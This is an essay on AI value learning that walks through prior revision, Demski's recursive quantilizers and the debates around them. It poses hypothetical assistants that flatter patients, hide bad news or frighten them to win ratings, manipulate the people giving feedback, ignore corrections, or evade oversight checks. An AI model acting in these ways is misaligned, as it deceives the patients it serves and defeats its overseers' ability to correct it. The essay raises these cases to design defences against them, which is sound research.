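On a finite list, all the changes that Jeffrey allows meet the condition, because he doesn't let a probability rise from zero. In this formal sense, a learner that makes these changes still has a fixed prior. But that may mean little, as the second row shows. We can describe the coin learner's sensible retreat as conditioning only if we suppose that it observed an event it had considered almost impossible.

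Raising a hypothesis's probability from zero fails the condition, so this change can't be conditioning on the old list. But a sceptic who knows about the new hypothesis can rewrite the old list, moving some of the catch-all's probability to "fair". Sterkenburg and de Heide use a related construction. Suppose we specify which hypotheses people would propose after every possible sequence of data, and what probabilities those hypotheses would get. Multiplying the learner's successive predictions then gives a single probability distribution over whole sequences. An ordinary Bayesian with this distribution as its prior would make the same next-step predictions as the open-minded learner, though the two might disagree about events further ahead.

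In this sense, the open-minded coin learner and the learner that can never consider a fair coin both have fixed priors, but only the open-minded one will predict the coin well. We can describe either learner as having a fixed prior after the fact, so the description doesn't show that the learner was rigid. Nobody could have written down the open-minded learner's prior beforehand, because it contains everything that people would have thought of in response to data they hadn't seen.

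A redescription also doesn't show that the change was reasonable. If flattery moves the assistant from 0.62 to 0.5, the same invented E accounts for that change. Huttegger treats the existence of a suitable larger space as, at most, a necessary condition for rational learning.

Huttegger's extension of the theorem is more demanding, because it considers all the beliefs that an agent might end up with. Conditioning can produce the possible later beliefs P₁, …, Pₙ if and only if there are weights Bᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

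P(ω) = Σᵢ Bᵢ · Pᵢ(ω) for every ω

An assistant whose belief in comfort is 0.62 passes if that belief will move to either 0.5 or 0.8, because weights of 0.6 and 0.4 average those values to 0.62. It fails if the belief will move to either 0.7 or 0.9, even though each of those moves would pass by itself, because the belief will rise whatever happens. This test resembles Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, but it allows any weights, not only the agent's own expectations.

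Some absurd cases pass even this test. Huttegger describes an agent that will end up in one of two states of belief. In each, it will be 90% sure that it is in the other. As long as its prior is an average of the two, there is a larger space in which the agent is conditioning on evidence.

### A moral consideration nobody listed

An assistant that advises patients has to act before anyone has completed its list, so it needs to allow for values that nobody has thought of. Shimony could leave the catch-all without a number because he was concerned with scientific inference. The assistant needs at least an upper limit. On its original prior, it values care at home at 6.96 and more treatment at 5.28. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 10, and the catch-all has probability c. At worst, the unlisted value favours more treatment by the full 10 points, so care at home is still the better choice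 if

1.68 × (1 − c) > 10c

which holds when c is below about 0.14. An assistant that is confident of this can recommend home care without knowing what it has missed. If c might be higher, it should perhaps first ask the patient whether anything else matters to them.

Now suppose someone thinks of a new hypothesis, that the patient puts independence first. Unlike "fair", which by definition means that a coin lands heads half the time, "independence first" doesn't specify a probability of accepting a gruelling treatment. The designer therefore has to extend the human model as well as the value prior, and might guess 0.45. If the new hypothesis gets a prior of 0.1 and the patient has accepted 9 treatments out of 20, Wenmackers and Romeijn's method raises its probability to 0.23. Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's restrictions, it stays at 0.1 until the patient makes further choices.

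A moral argument can introduce a hypothesis that the patient's choices don't test. A nurse might point out that care at home would fall on the patient's daughter, who would have to give up her job, and that the daughter's life should count too. This adds a utility function in which the daughter matters, but it doesn't predict what the patient will choose, so its probability relative to the alternatives will stay where the staff set it. Later data can make up for a poor prior over scientific hypotheses, but the staff can improve this prior only through further argument or other evidence that people agree bears on the question.

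Anyone who can raise new considerations therefore has some power over what the assistant does. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study a similar problem for agents that commit to the plan that looked best at the outset. They propose that when such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should adopt the prior it now believes it should have had at the start, then choose its plan again. They stress that changing the prior in this way is not conditioning.

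Their example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice plans never to swerve, because her rival can predict this and will swerve. When the rival keeps going, it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she decides that her prior probability of facing such a driver should have been above 1/10, her best plan is to swerve. A sane rival who foresees this will keep going to make her consider that possibility and swerve.

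Alice could protect herself by ignoring new possibilities, but then she would crash into drivers who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer an open-minded Alice, even though others can exploit her. They leave open whether agents should be equally open-minded about their values. In the clinic, a drug company's representative could tell the assistant only the real moral considerations that favour the company's drug. Reverse Bayesianism and the catch-all would let the assistant take each consideration into account, but neither would reveal that the selection was biased.

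## Learning at every level at once

Even if the drug company's representative told the assistant only the truth, the staff would still need to correct its reasoning so that it asks who chose these considerations and what they left out. That correction isn't evidence about any patient's values, and the designer may have given the staff no way to make it. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes a system in which people could correct every part, including the part that handles corrections.

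### Learning without a trusted standard

Children learn a language from speech that contains many mistakes. Nobody can give them a complete set of rules, because linguists are still working the rules out, and the adults who correct them are sometimes wrong. Almost all children still learn to tell mistakes from correct usage, even in their own speech. Demski calls this kind of correctness normativity. Common usage, other people's judgements and explicit rules are all evidence of it, but none of them defines it.

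In a 2021 review of the essay, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman object that language has no single correct usage. For instance, newspapers and novels treat facts differently. This makes language an awkward example of a single ideal, but an assistant could still learn separate norms for separate settings.

Demski's requirements start from the assumption that any rating, rule or correction might be wrong, so the system should be able to reinterpret whole kinds of feedback. It might learn that a nurse's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad.

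People also need a way to give feedback they are unsure of. If a nurse is fairly confident that a patient puts comfort first, Jeffrey's rule lets her set the probability to, say, 0.8, but this overrides whatever probability the assistant had before. Demski prefers virtual evidence, where the nurse states only how strongly her impression favours comfort. If she says three to one, an assistant that started at 0.62 moves to 0.83, while one that had good reasons to start at 0.2 moves only to 0.43.

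Demski also doesn't expect anyone to write a perfect loss function at any level. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes the philosophical difficulty that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. Demski wants the system to learn that standard too, along with the standard for judging it, and so on. People can give feedback on only a few of these infinitely many levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

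People must also be able to give feedback on how the system reached an answer. Suppose patients rate the assistant's advice by pressing a button. The assistant could hypothesise that the ratings measure how well the advice served the patients, or that the button presses themselves are what matters. Every rating is a button press, so the second hypothesis predicts the ratings at least as well as the first, and more ratings won't refute it. The staff can reject it only by telling the assistant that this is the wrong way to think about ratings. Demski wants them to be able to give such feedback on the whole reasoning process, including any part that supervises the rest. The system should then generalise from the feedback, so that nobody has to find every bad line of reasoning by hand.

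### Why deleting one hypothesis teaches so little

A Bayesian assistant can accept feedback on its hypotheses in a crude way. If the staff reject hypothesis d, it sets the probability of d to zero and scales up the others:

P(h | not d) = P(h) ÷ (1 − P(d))

Suppose it is considering four hypotheses about what it should do, and the staff reject flattery.

| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
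| Win high ratings by flattering patients | 0.2 | 0 |
| Win high ratings by hiding bad news | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Win high ratings by making patients afraid to complain | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Serve what patients value | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The assistant raises the probabilities of hiding bad news and frightening patients by a quarter, whereas a person would conclude that every plan for winning ratings is suspect.

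Demski finds the same thing in Solomonoff's universal prior, where programs that begin with the same code form a family. Deleting one member makes its relatives more probable, although one might hope it would count against them. The hypotheses predict observations, but not which hypotheses people will reject, so the learner can't use a rejection as evidence about the rest of the family.

The designer could add a component that learns what rejected hypotheses have in common. But if that component learned the wrong lesson, such as that only the word "flattering" was the problem, the staff would need a way to correct its reasoning too, because it would be a new top level that their feedback on reasoning doesn't reach.

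### Quantilizers

Demski built a system out of quantilizers to show that the requirements could be met together. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, maximising is dangerous when the utility function leaves out something people care about. For instance, an agent that maximises its stock market winnings might do so even if that causes a crash.

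A quantilizer needs a value function that scores actions, a "safe" distribution over actions that rarely leads to catastrophe, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the safe distribution. It then picks among these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the safe distribution. So if the safe distribution leads to catastrophe with probability c, then

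probability of catastrophe ≤ c/q

Suppose the clinic's doctors have written 10,000 care plans, and one contains a fatal error. For a plan picked at random, c is 0.0001. If the assistant instead picks at random from the top-scoring 1%, the fatal plan is at worst one of 100 candidates.

| q | Plans it may pick | Largest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
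| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

With q = 1 the assistant imitates the doctors, and with the smallest q it takes the top-scoring plan, which may be the fatal one. *When to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that no method can get a higher expected score than quantilization without making some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the safe distribution. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of c, since picking from the top 1% would guarantee nothing if one plan in a hundred were fatal.

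### Quantilizing the quantilizer's inputs

A quantilizer relies only partly on its value function, which suits a designer who expects any value function to have faults. But someone still has to supply the value function, the safe distribution and q. Demski's recursive quantilizers learn all three by quantilizing them too.

The system works with objects that each contain four things: an answer to the task (here, a care plan), a value function for judging other objects, a safe distribution over objects, and a value of q. It proceeds as follows:

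1. Draw three objects at random from a starting distribution.
2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the third.
3. Quantilize with these inputs, which produces a new object.
4. Repeat this with fresh draws to build up a new distribution over objects, and use that as the starting point for the next round.
5. Stop when another round leaves the distribution unchanged. Draw an object from it and use its care plan.

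A distribution is called stationary if another round doesn't change it. By the time the distribution is stationary, an object may depend on many draws from the starting distribution, since the number can grow from 3 after one round to 243 after five.

The same objects propose care plans, criteria for judging plans, and criteria for judging those criteria, so the staff can give feedback at any level. They can reject a plan or criticise a value function for rewarding flattery. They can also teach objects to examine one another's code and give suspicious code a low score. The system assigns a probability to each possible starting distribution and lowers it for those that tend to produce what the staff rejected.

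The system can't average these starting distributions into one, for much the same reason that the assistant couldn't reduce A and B to 0.62 for both Ruth and Omar. Suppose a step works only when two draws are the same type. If the starting objects are either all type X or all type Y, the step always works. Under a single half-and-half distribution, the step would work only half the time.

Demski pointed out two serious faults in this design. One is that a fixed procedure translates each piece of feedback into an update. The system might learn that nurses give harsh ratings before lunch, but it would still update on those ratings in the same way.

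The other fault is that the starting distribution has become a new top level. It determines which of many stationary distributions the system reaches, and some of those are absurd. A harmful object at the start could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle flaws, and be gone by the end, so staff who inspected the final distribution wouldn't find it. They could delete it from the starting distribution, but because no earlier round selected it, the deletion wouldn't count against any general way of selecting objects. Jérémy likewise warns that a level which accepts feedback about itself would depend heavily on its initial prior, and that two such systems might not reach the same conclusions.

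### What the revised version repaired

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published a few weeks later in 2020, addresses both faults. The method now quantilizes over question-answering systems, which can be asked for a care plan, a value function or a safe distribution. People supply an initial safe distribution and an initial value function based on a literal reading of all their feedback. Quantilizing with these gives the first distribution over systems. In each later round, one system drawn from the latest distribution supplies the value function, and another, drawn independently, supplies the safe distribution. Demski leaves the choice of q open, but suggests either keeping it constant or asking a third system for it.

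Every round reuses the same pool of feedback. Suppose the pool contains ratings that nurses gave before lunch and one nurse's remark that she is always harsh when hungry. The initial value function takes every rating at face value and ignores the remark. The systems it selects may understand the remark and so propose value functions that discount those ratings. The next generation may interpret the pool better still.

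People want the system to be able to reinterpret anything they say, but a system with that freedom could explain away every objection. In the revised design, literal feedback therefore always shapes the first round. If a system behaves badly, the staff can add a rule against that behaviour, and another against systems that fail to penalise it in others. Any system that breaks these rules does badly before cleverer interpretations have any effect.

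Feedback on reasoning now also applies to the systems selected in the first round. The pool can include examples of people inspecting a system's code or watching it work and marking particular steps as bad. The selected systems learn to judge other systems in the same way.

The revised design resembles Christiano's iterated amplification, where a person answers hard questions with help from an AI, a new AI learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. In Christiano's design, a person makes the decisions at every stage, which may be safer but may also limit what the system can do. Demski would use human reasoning only as a starting point and let the system improve on it in ways approved by people or by systems trained on their judgements.

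A practical version would train an efficient approximation of the distribution after each round. The larger difficulty is that the ideal assumes all the feedback is available at the outset, whereas in practice people would add to it as they saw what the system did. After several rounds, a system might assign such a high probability to the staff being mistaken about something important that it ignores their new comments. Demski suggests restarting from scratch with the enlarged pool of feedback, at least early in training. That would be expensive, and it is hard to know when it is safe to stop restarting.

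### How risk grows with each round

Demski ended the same essay by doubting that quantilizers were the right starting point. Their bound holds for one selection, and this design makes many. If the output of each round serves as the safe distribution for the next, n rounds give a bound of

c/qⁿ

With c = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one round and 1 after two, so it no longer guarantees anything. Raising q to 0.5 delays this only until the fourteenth round.

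The real risk could be much lower than the bound. If each round made the systems better at recognising catastrophes, the risk might start at 0.01 and halve each round, which would keep the total below 0.02 however many rounds there were. But Demski had no argument that the systems would improve fast enough. A comment under the essay suggests requiring each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe and stopping when none can. The existing systems would still have to estimate that chance, though, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

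The safe distribution is also hard to find. A care plan written by a doctor is usually harmless, but a randomly chosen AI system may not be. Suppose one candidate in a million fits the feedback well and has roughly the right values, while ten in a million fit it badly but have other coherent values that they would pass on. To have a good chance of selecting the right one, q must be around one in a million. But c is at least ten in a million, so c/q is at least 10. The same comment proposes sampling only small changes to a system that is already good. This should help if small changes are rarely disastrous, but changing a single answer could be disastrous, for example if the system's new value function preferred successors with the opposite values.

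A poor choice can also spread, because each new system depends on two earlier ones, its parents. Suppose, for simplicity, that every system is either sound or corrupt, and 1% are corrupt at the start. If both parents are of the same type, the new system is always of that type too. Whether corruption spreads then depends on what happens when only one parent is corrupt.

| Rounds | Share corrupt if one corrupt parent is enough | Share corrupt if the sound parent prevents it 75% of the time |
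|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 99.997% | 0.001% |

When few systems are corrupt, the number of pairs that include a corrupt system is about twice the number of corrupt systems. Corruption therefore dies out if the sound parent in such a pair prevents it more than half the time, and otherwise it spreads. Demski saw nothing in the design that guarantees this correction. A good value function might catch the errors in a poor safe distribution, but only if that distribution contained some good candidates.

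Other problems would remain even if the risk stayed low. People can give useful feedback on a system's reasoning only if they can understand it, which would require much better tools for looking inside AI systems. A straightforward implementation also has to run a candidate program to evaluate it, so a harmful program could do damage while running even if the system gives it a tiny probability.

### Whether a fixed interpretation would do

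Rohin Shah, whose experiments on learning people's biases came up earlier, questioned whether all these levels were necessary. People often miss considerations in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case. They can say whether a care plan is cruel, but may have little useful feedback on how to judge a method for judging value functions. In the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah asked what the system would gain from accepting feedback at levels where nobody could give any, and why it shouldn't stop at level five if people couldn't go further.

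Demski answered that lessons can transfer between levels. A system that has to answer questions at every level can't store a separate method for each, so its methods will share parts. If the staff correct a judgement at level three, the correction changes those shared parts. The correction also shows how level four should judge level three, and gives indirect evidence about what level five should approve. Some feedback applies at every level from the start, such as a warning against hypotheses that manipulate the people giving feedback. If people fail at level six only because they can't keep so many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had the feedback they would give with a better memory.

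Transfer could plausibly happen this way, but that is not evidence that it would go well. The simplest extrapolation from people's feedback might be that they become confused at high levels, and the system could imitate their confusion. Demski recognised this danger and would explicitly teach the system not to imitate the confusion.

Shah instead suggests choosing an interpretation of feedback that is good enough for current systems and replacing it as they improve. Noisy rationality, for example, is a crude model of people, but it has worked well in practice, perhaps because it treats all feedback as uncertain. A system trained with a simple interpretation might also learn a more careful one on its own.

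Demski expects any fixed interpretation to become brittle as systems grow more capable. Suppose the way doctors phrase the question leads 70% of patients to accept a treatment that is bad for them. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality always infers that the more common choice is the better one. With β = 1, it infers that accepting is worth 0.85 more than refusing, and observing more patients only makes it more confident. Shah agreed that this is a weakness, but thought designers could update the model before it did serious harm.

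They therefore disagreed mainly about how much warning people would get. Shah didn't think we needed a method that works at every level of capability, as long as we could notice when one failed, fix it and continue. In the meantime, a system could act only in situations on an approved list and otherwise fall back on a safe default. Demski worried that a system might turn out more capable than its designers thought, and so escape the checks they had built for a weaker one. Shah's plan is more practical where failures are visible. It offers less protection against a model of patients that predicts their choices well but is wrong about their values, since nothing would seem to have failed.

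Shah also saw a dilemma in learning to interpret feedback. If early feedback determines how the system reads later feedback, an early mistake could become permanent. If the order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the interpretation can improve. Demski proposed restarting training with the whole pool, so that the literal reading and the improved ones all apply to every piece of feedback. Shah still thought the first reading might lock in a bad way of interpreting the rest, and they left the question unresolved.

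### Treating human input as communication

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested starting from the fact that people who give feedback are trying to say something. Suppose the assistant thinks a patient is equally likely to put comfort or independence first. The patient could say "I'd like to be at home", which is true in either case, or "I don't want anyone nursing me", which is true only if independence comes first. If the patient says the first, taking it literally leaves the probabilities equal. But a patient who put independence first and wanted to make that clear would have mentioned nursing, so the assistant should lean towards comfort.

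In the discussion under *Learning Normativity*, Wentworth describes this as a communication prior. Let X be the message, Y what the sender wants to convey, and M the fact that the sender chose X to make the listener believe Y as strongly as possible. The listener uses P(Y | M) instead of P(Y | X). The definition is circular because M refers to how the listener will interpret the message, which depends on M. As with recursive quantilizers, a search for a stable point replaces the successive levels of interpretation. Real people don't choose their words perfectly, so Wentworth would replace the ideal sender with a rough model of a human sender.

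The system could even treat its own source code as evidence of what its programmers meant. They wrote the code because they expected it to produce a good estimate of human values. If the system found two figures swapped in its model of humans, it might conclude that the programmers had made a mistake and act on what they intended.

Demski agreed that the system has to understand feedback as communication, which the first version of recursive quantilizers did not do at all. But starting with that understanding means building in a particular model of communication that the system might never move beyond. An assistant that misunderstood how people communicate could also misunderstand what its programmers meant by the code. Wentworth largely accepted this and said there was essentially no theory showing that a system could move beyond its initial model.

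### What would still be fixed

In *Normativity* (2020), Demski defends the wider philosophical idea by drawing on Yudkowsky's advice about assumptions that we can't justify from anything more basic. Yudkowsky recommends that we keep examining such an assumption with all the intelligence we have, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption, rather than accept it and refuse to examine it further.

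He also holds that a mind has to be "created already in motion", since no argument will persuade a rock. An explanation that only describes the assistant therefore ends with its code and the machine that runs it, but any assumption in that code is still open to criticism when the question is what the assistant should believe. Demski thinks value learning too often stops at description, taking people's values to be whatever they say or choose.

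An infinite tower of levels might itself seem to need one more level to oversee it. Demski answers with a comparison from set theory. Ordinal numbers describe positions in a sequence. The position after all the finite ones is ω, and the next is ω + 1, which is later. Cardinal numbers describe how many things there are, and adding one thing to an infinite collection leaves its size unchanged:

ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀

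Demski wants a system like the cardinal, in which another level of oversight adds nothing because the system already oversees itself. Every stationary distribution formally has this property, including the absurd ones, so the property isn't enough to make a system trustworthy.

A commenter called Bunthut objected that Demski's system would still need a formal framework with its own assumptions, so it couldn't revise everything. If it could, only physics would limit what it might become, and it would be hard to call the result rational.

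Demski compared the part that stays fixed to computer hardware. A program normally can't rewire the computer it runs on, but the computer puts few limits on what the program does. Solomonoff induction can also learn a huge variety of programs, but it can't learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose among them. Demski is aiming for something in between, a fixed underlying learning system that could learn any way of selecting hypotheses.

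The comparison with hardware explains how a fixed foundation can be permissive, but a computer that can run any program has no bias toward particular programs. A learner needs a bias toward some conclusions to generalise beyond its data. In recursive quantilizers, that bias starts with the initial distribution and the value function that takes feedback literally. Unlike the choice of hardware, the choice of these starting points can lead to different values even with the same feedback. Their influence might fade over many rounds, as it did in the two-state chain, but Demski has no proof that it would.

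Another commenter preferred a circular picture, in which we repair our beliefs like sailors rebuilding a ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Demski did not object in principle, but noted that most theories of this kind use a fixed measure of how well beliefs fit together, and that this measure might need revision too.

### Later work

Demski continued this work in the series *Pointing at Normativity*. A 2024 post in the series describes "complete feedback", which replaces the tree of quantilizers with the betting market from logical induction and lets trainers add any trader they like. The latest post, from about 2025, is about merging prediction with evidence.

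Suppose a trader keeps betting that flattering advice is good. The staff can add a second trader that predicts those bets and makes the opposite ones, which cancels the first trader's influence. This rejects a way of thinking as well as its conclusions, and it needs no separate supervising level because the second trader is part of the same market. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, trainers normally supply only rewards, which can't rule out the hypothesis that whatever gets rewarded is good.

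The system accepts all the feedback it has received, but it doesn't have to trust feedback it expects in future. Trainers should teach it to distrust any feedback it would get by manipulating them. Demski calls feedback legitimate if people gave it without such interference. This might remove the reason to manipulate people, but an assistant with a mistaken idea of legitimacy might alter itself to ignore sound corrections. Demski left open whether a design can avoid both problems, and what guarantees of good learning are possible when people can give feedback on everything.

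Complete feedback is meant to be necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the staff still have to recognise a harmful trader before they can oppose it. One commenter also worried that if training continually pushes a system towards accurate predictions, the system might learn to get round human interventions that make its predictions worse.

In *seeking collaborators*, Demski describes related work on tiling, which studies when an agent would choose to create successors that reason the way it does. A limited result exists for agents based on logical induction. Demski hopes to extend it using open-minded updatelessness, the approach that led Alice to reconsider her plan in the game of chicken.

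*Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, an outside assessment from 2024, compares Demski's recursive quantilizers with two other ways to learn values when there is no correct answer to learn from. One is Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms's model of how people settle on conventions, and the other is Richard Pettigrew's method of weighing a person's past, present and future values together. The assessment ranks Demski's approach as the most promising because it aims at improvement while leaving values open to revision, but also considers it hard to implement. The ranking is based on the author's judgement of the designs, and an experiment is planned for later.

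Engineers have had more success with the modest idea that feedback should contain more than a score. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes a system that searches for drug molecules. An evaluator writes comments on the best candidates, and an editor uses the accumulated comments to revise the molecules. The system kept improving for up to 1,000 rounds, far longer than standard methods in which a model refines its own work. The comments change the molecules, but the evaluator remains the outer objective. Demski's proposal would also let people correct the evaluator and whatever the system used to interpret their corrections.
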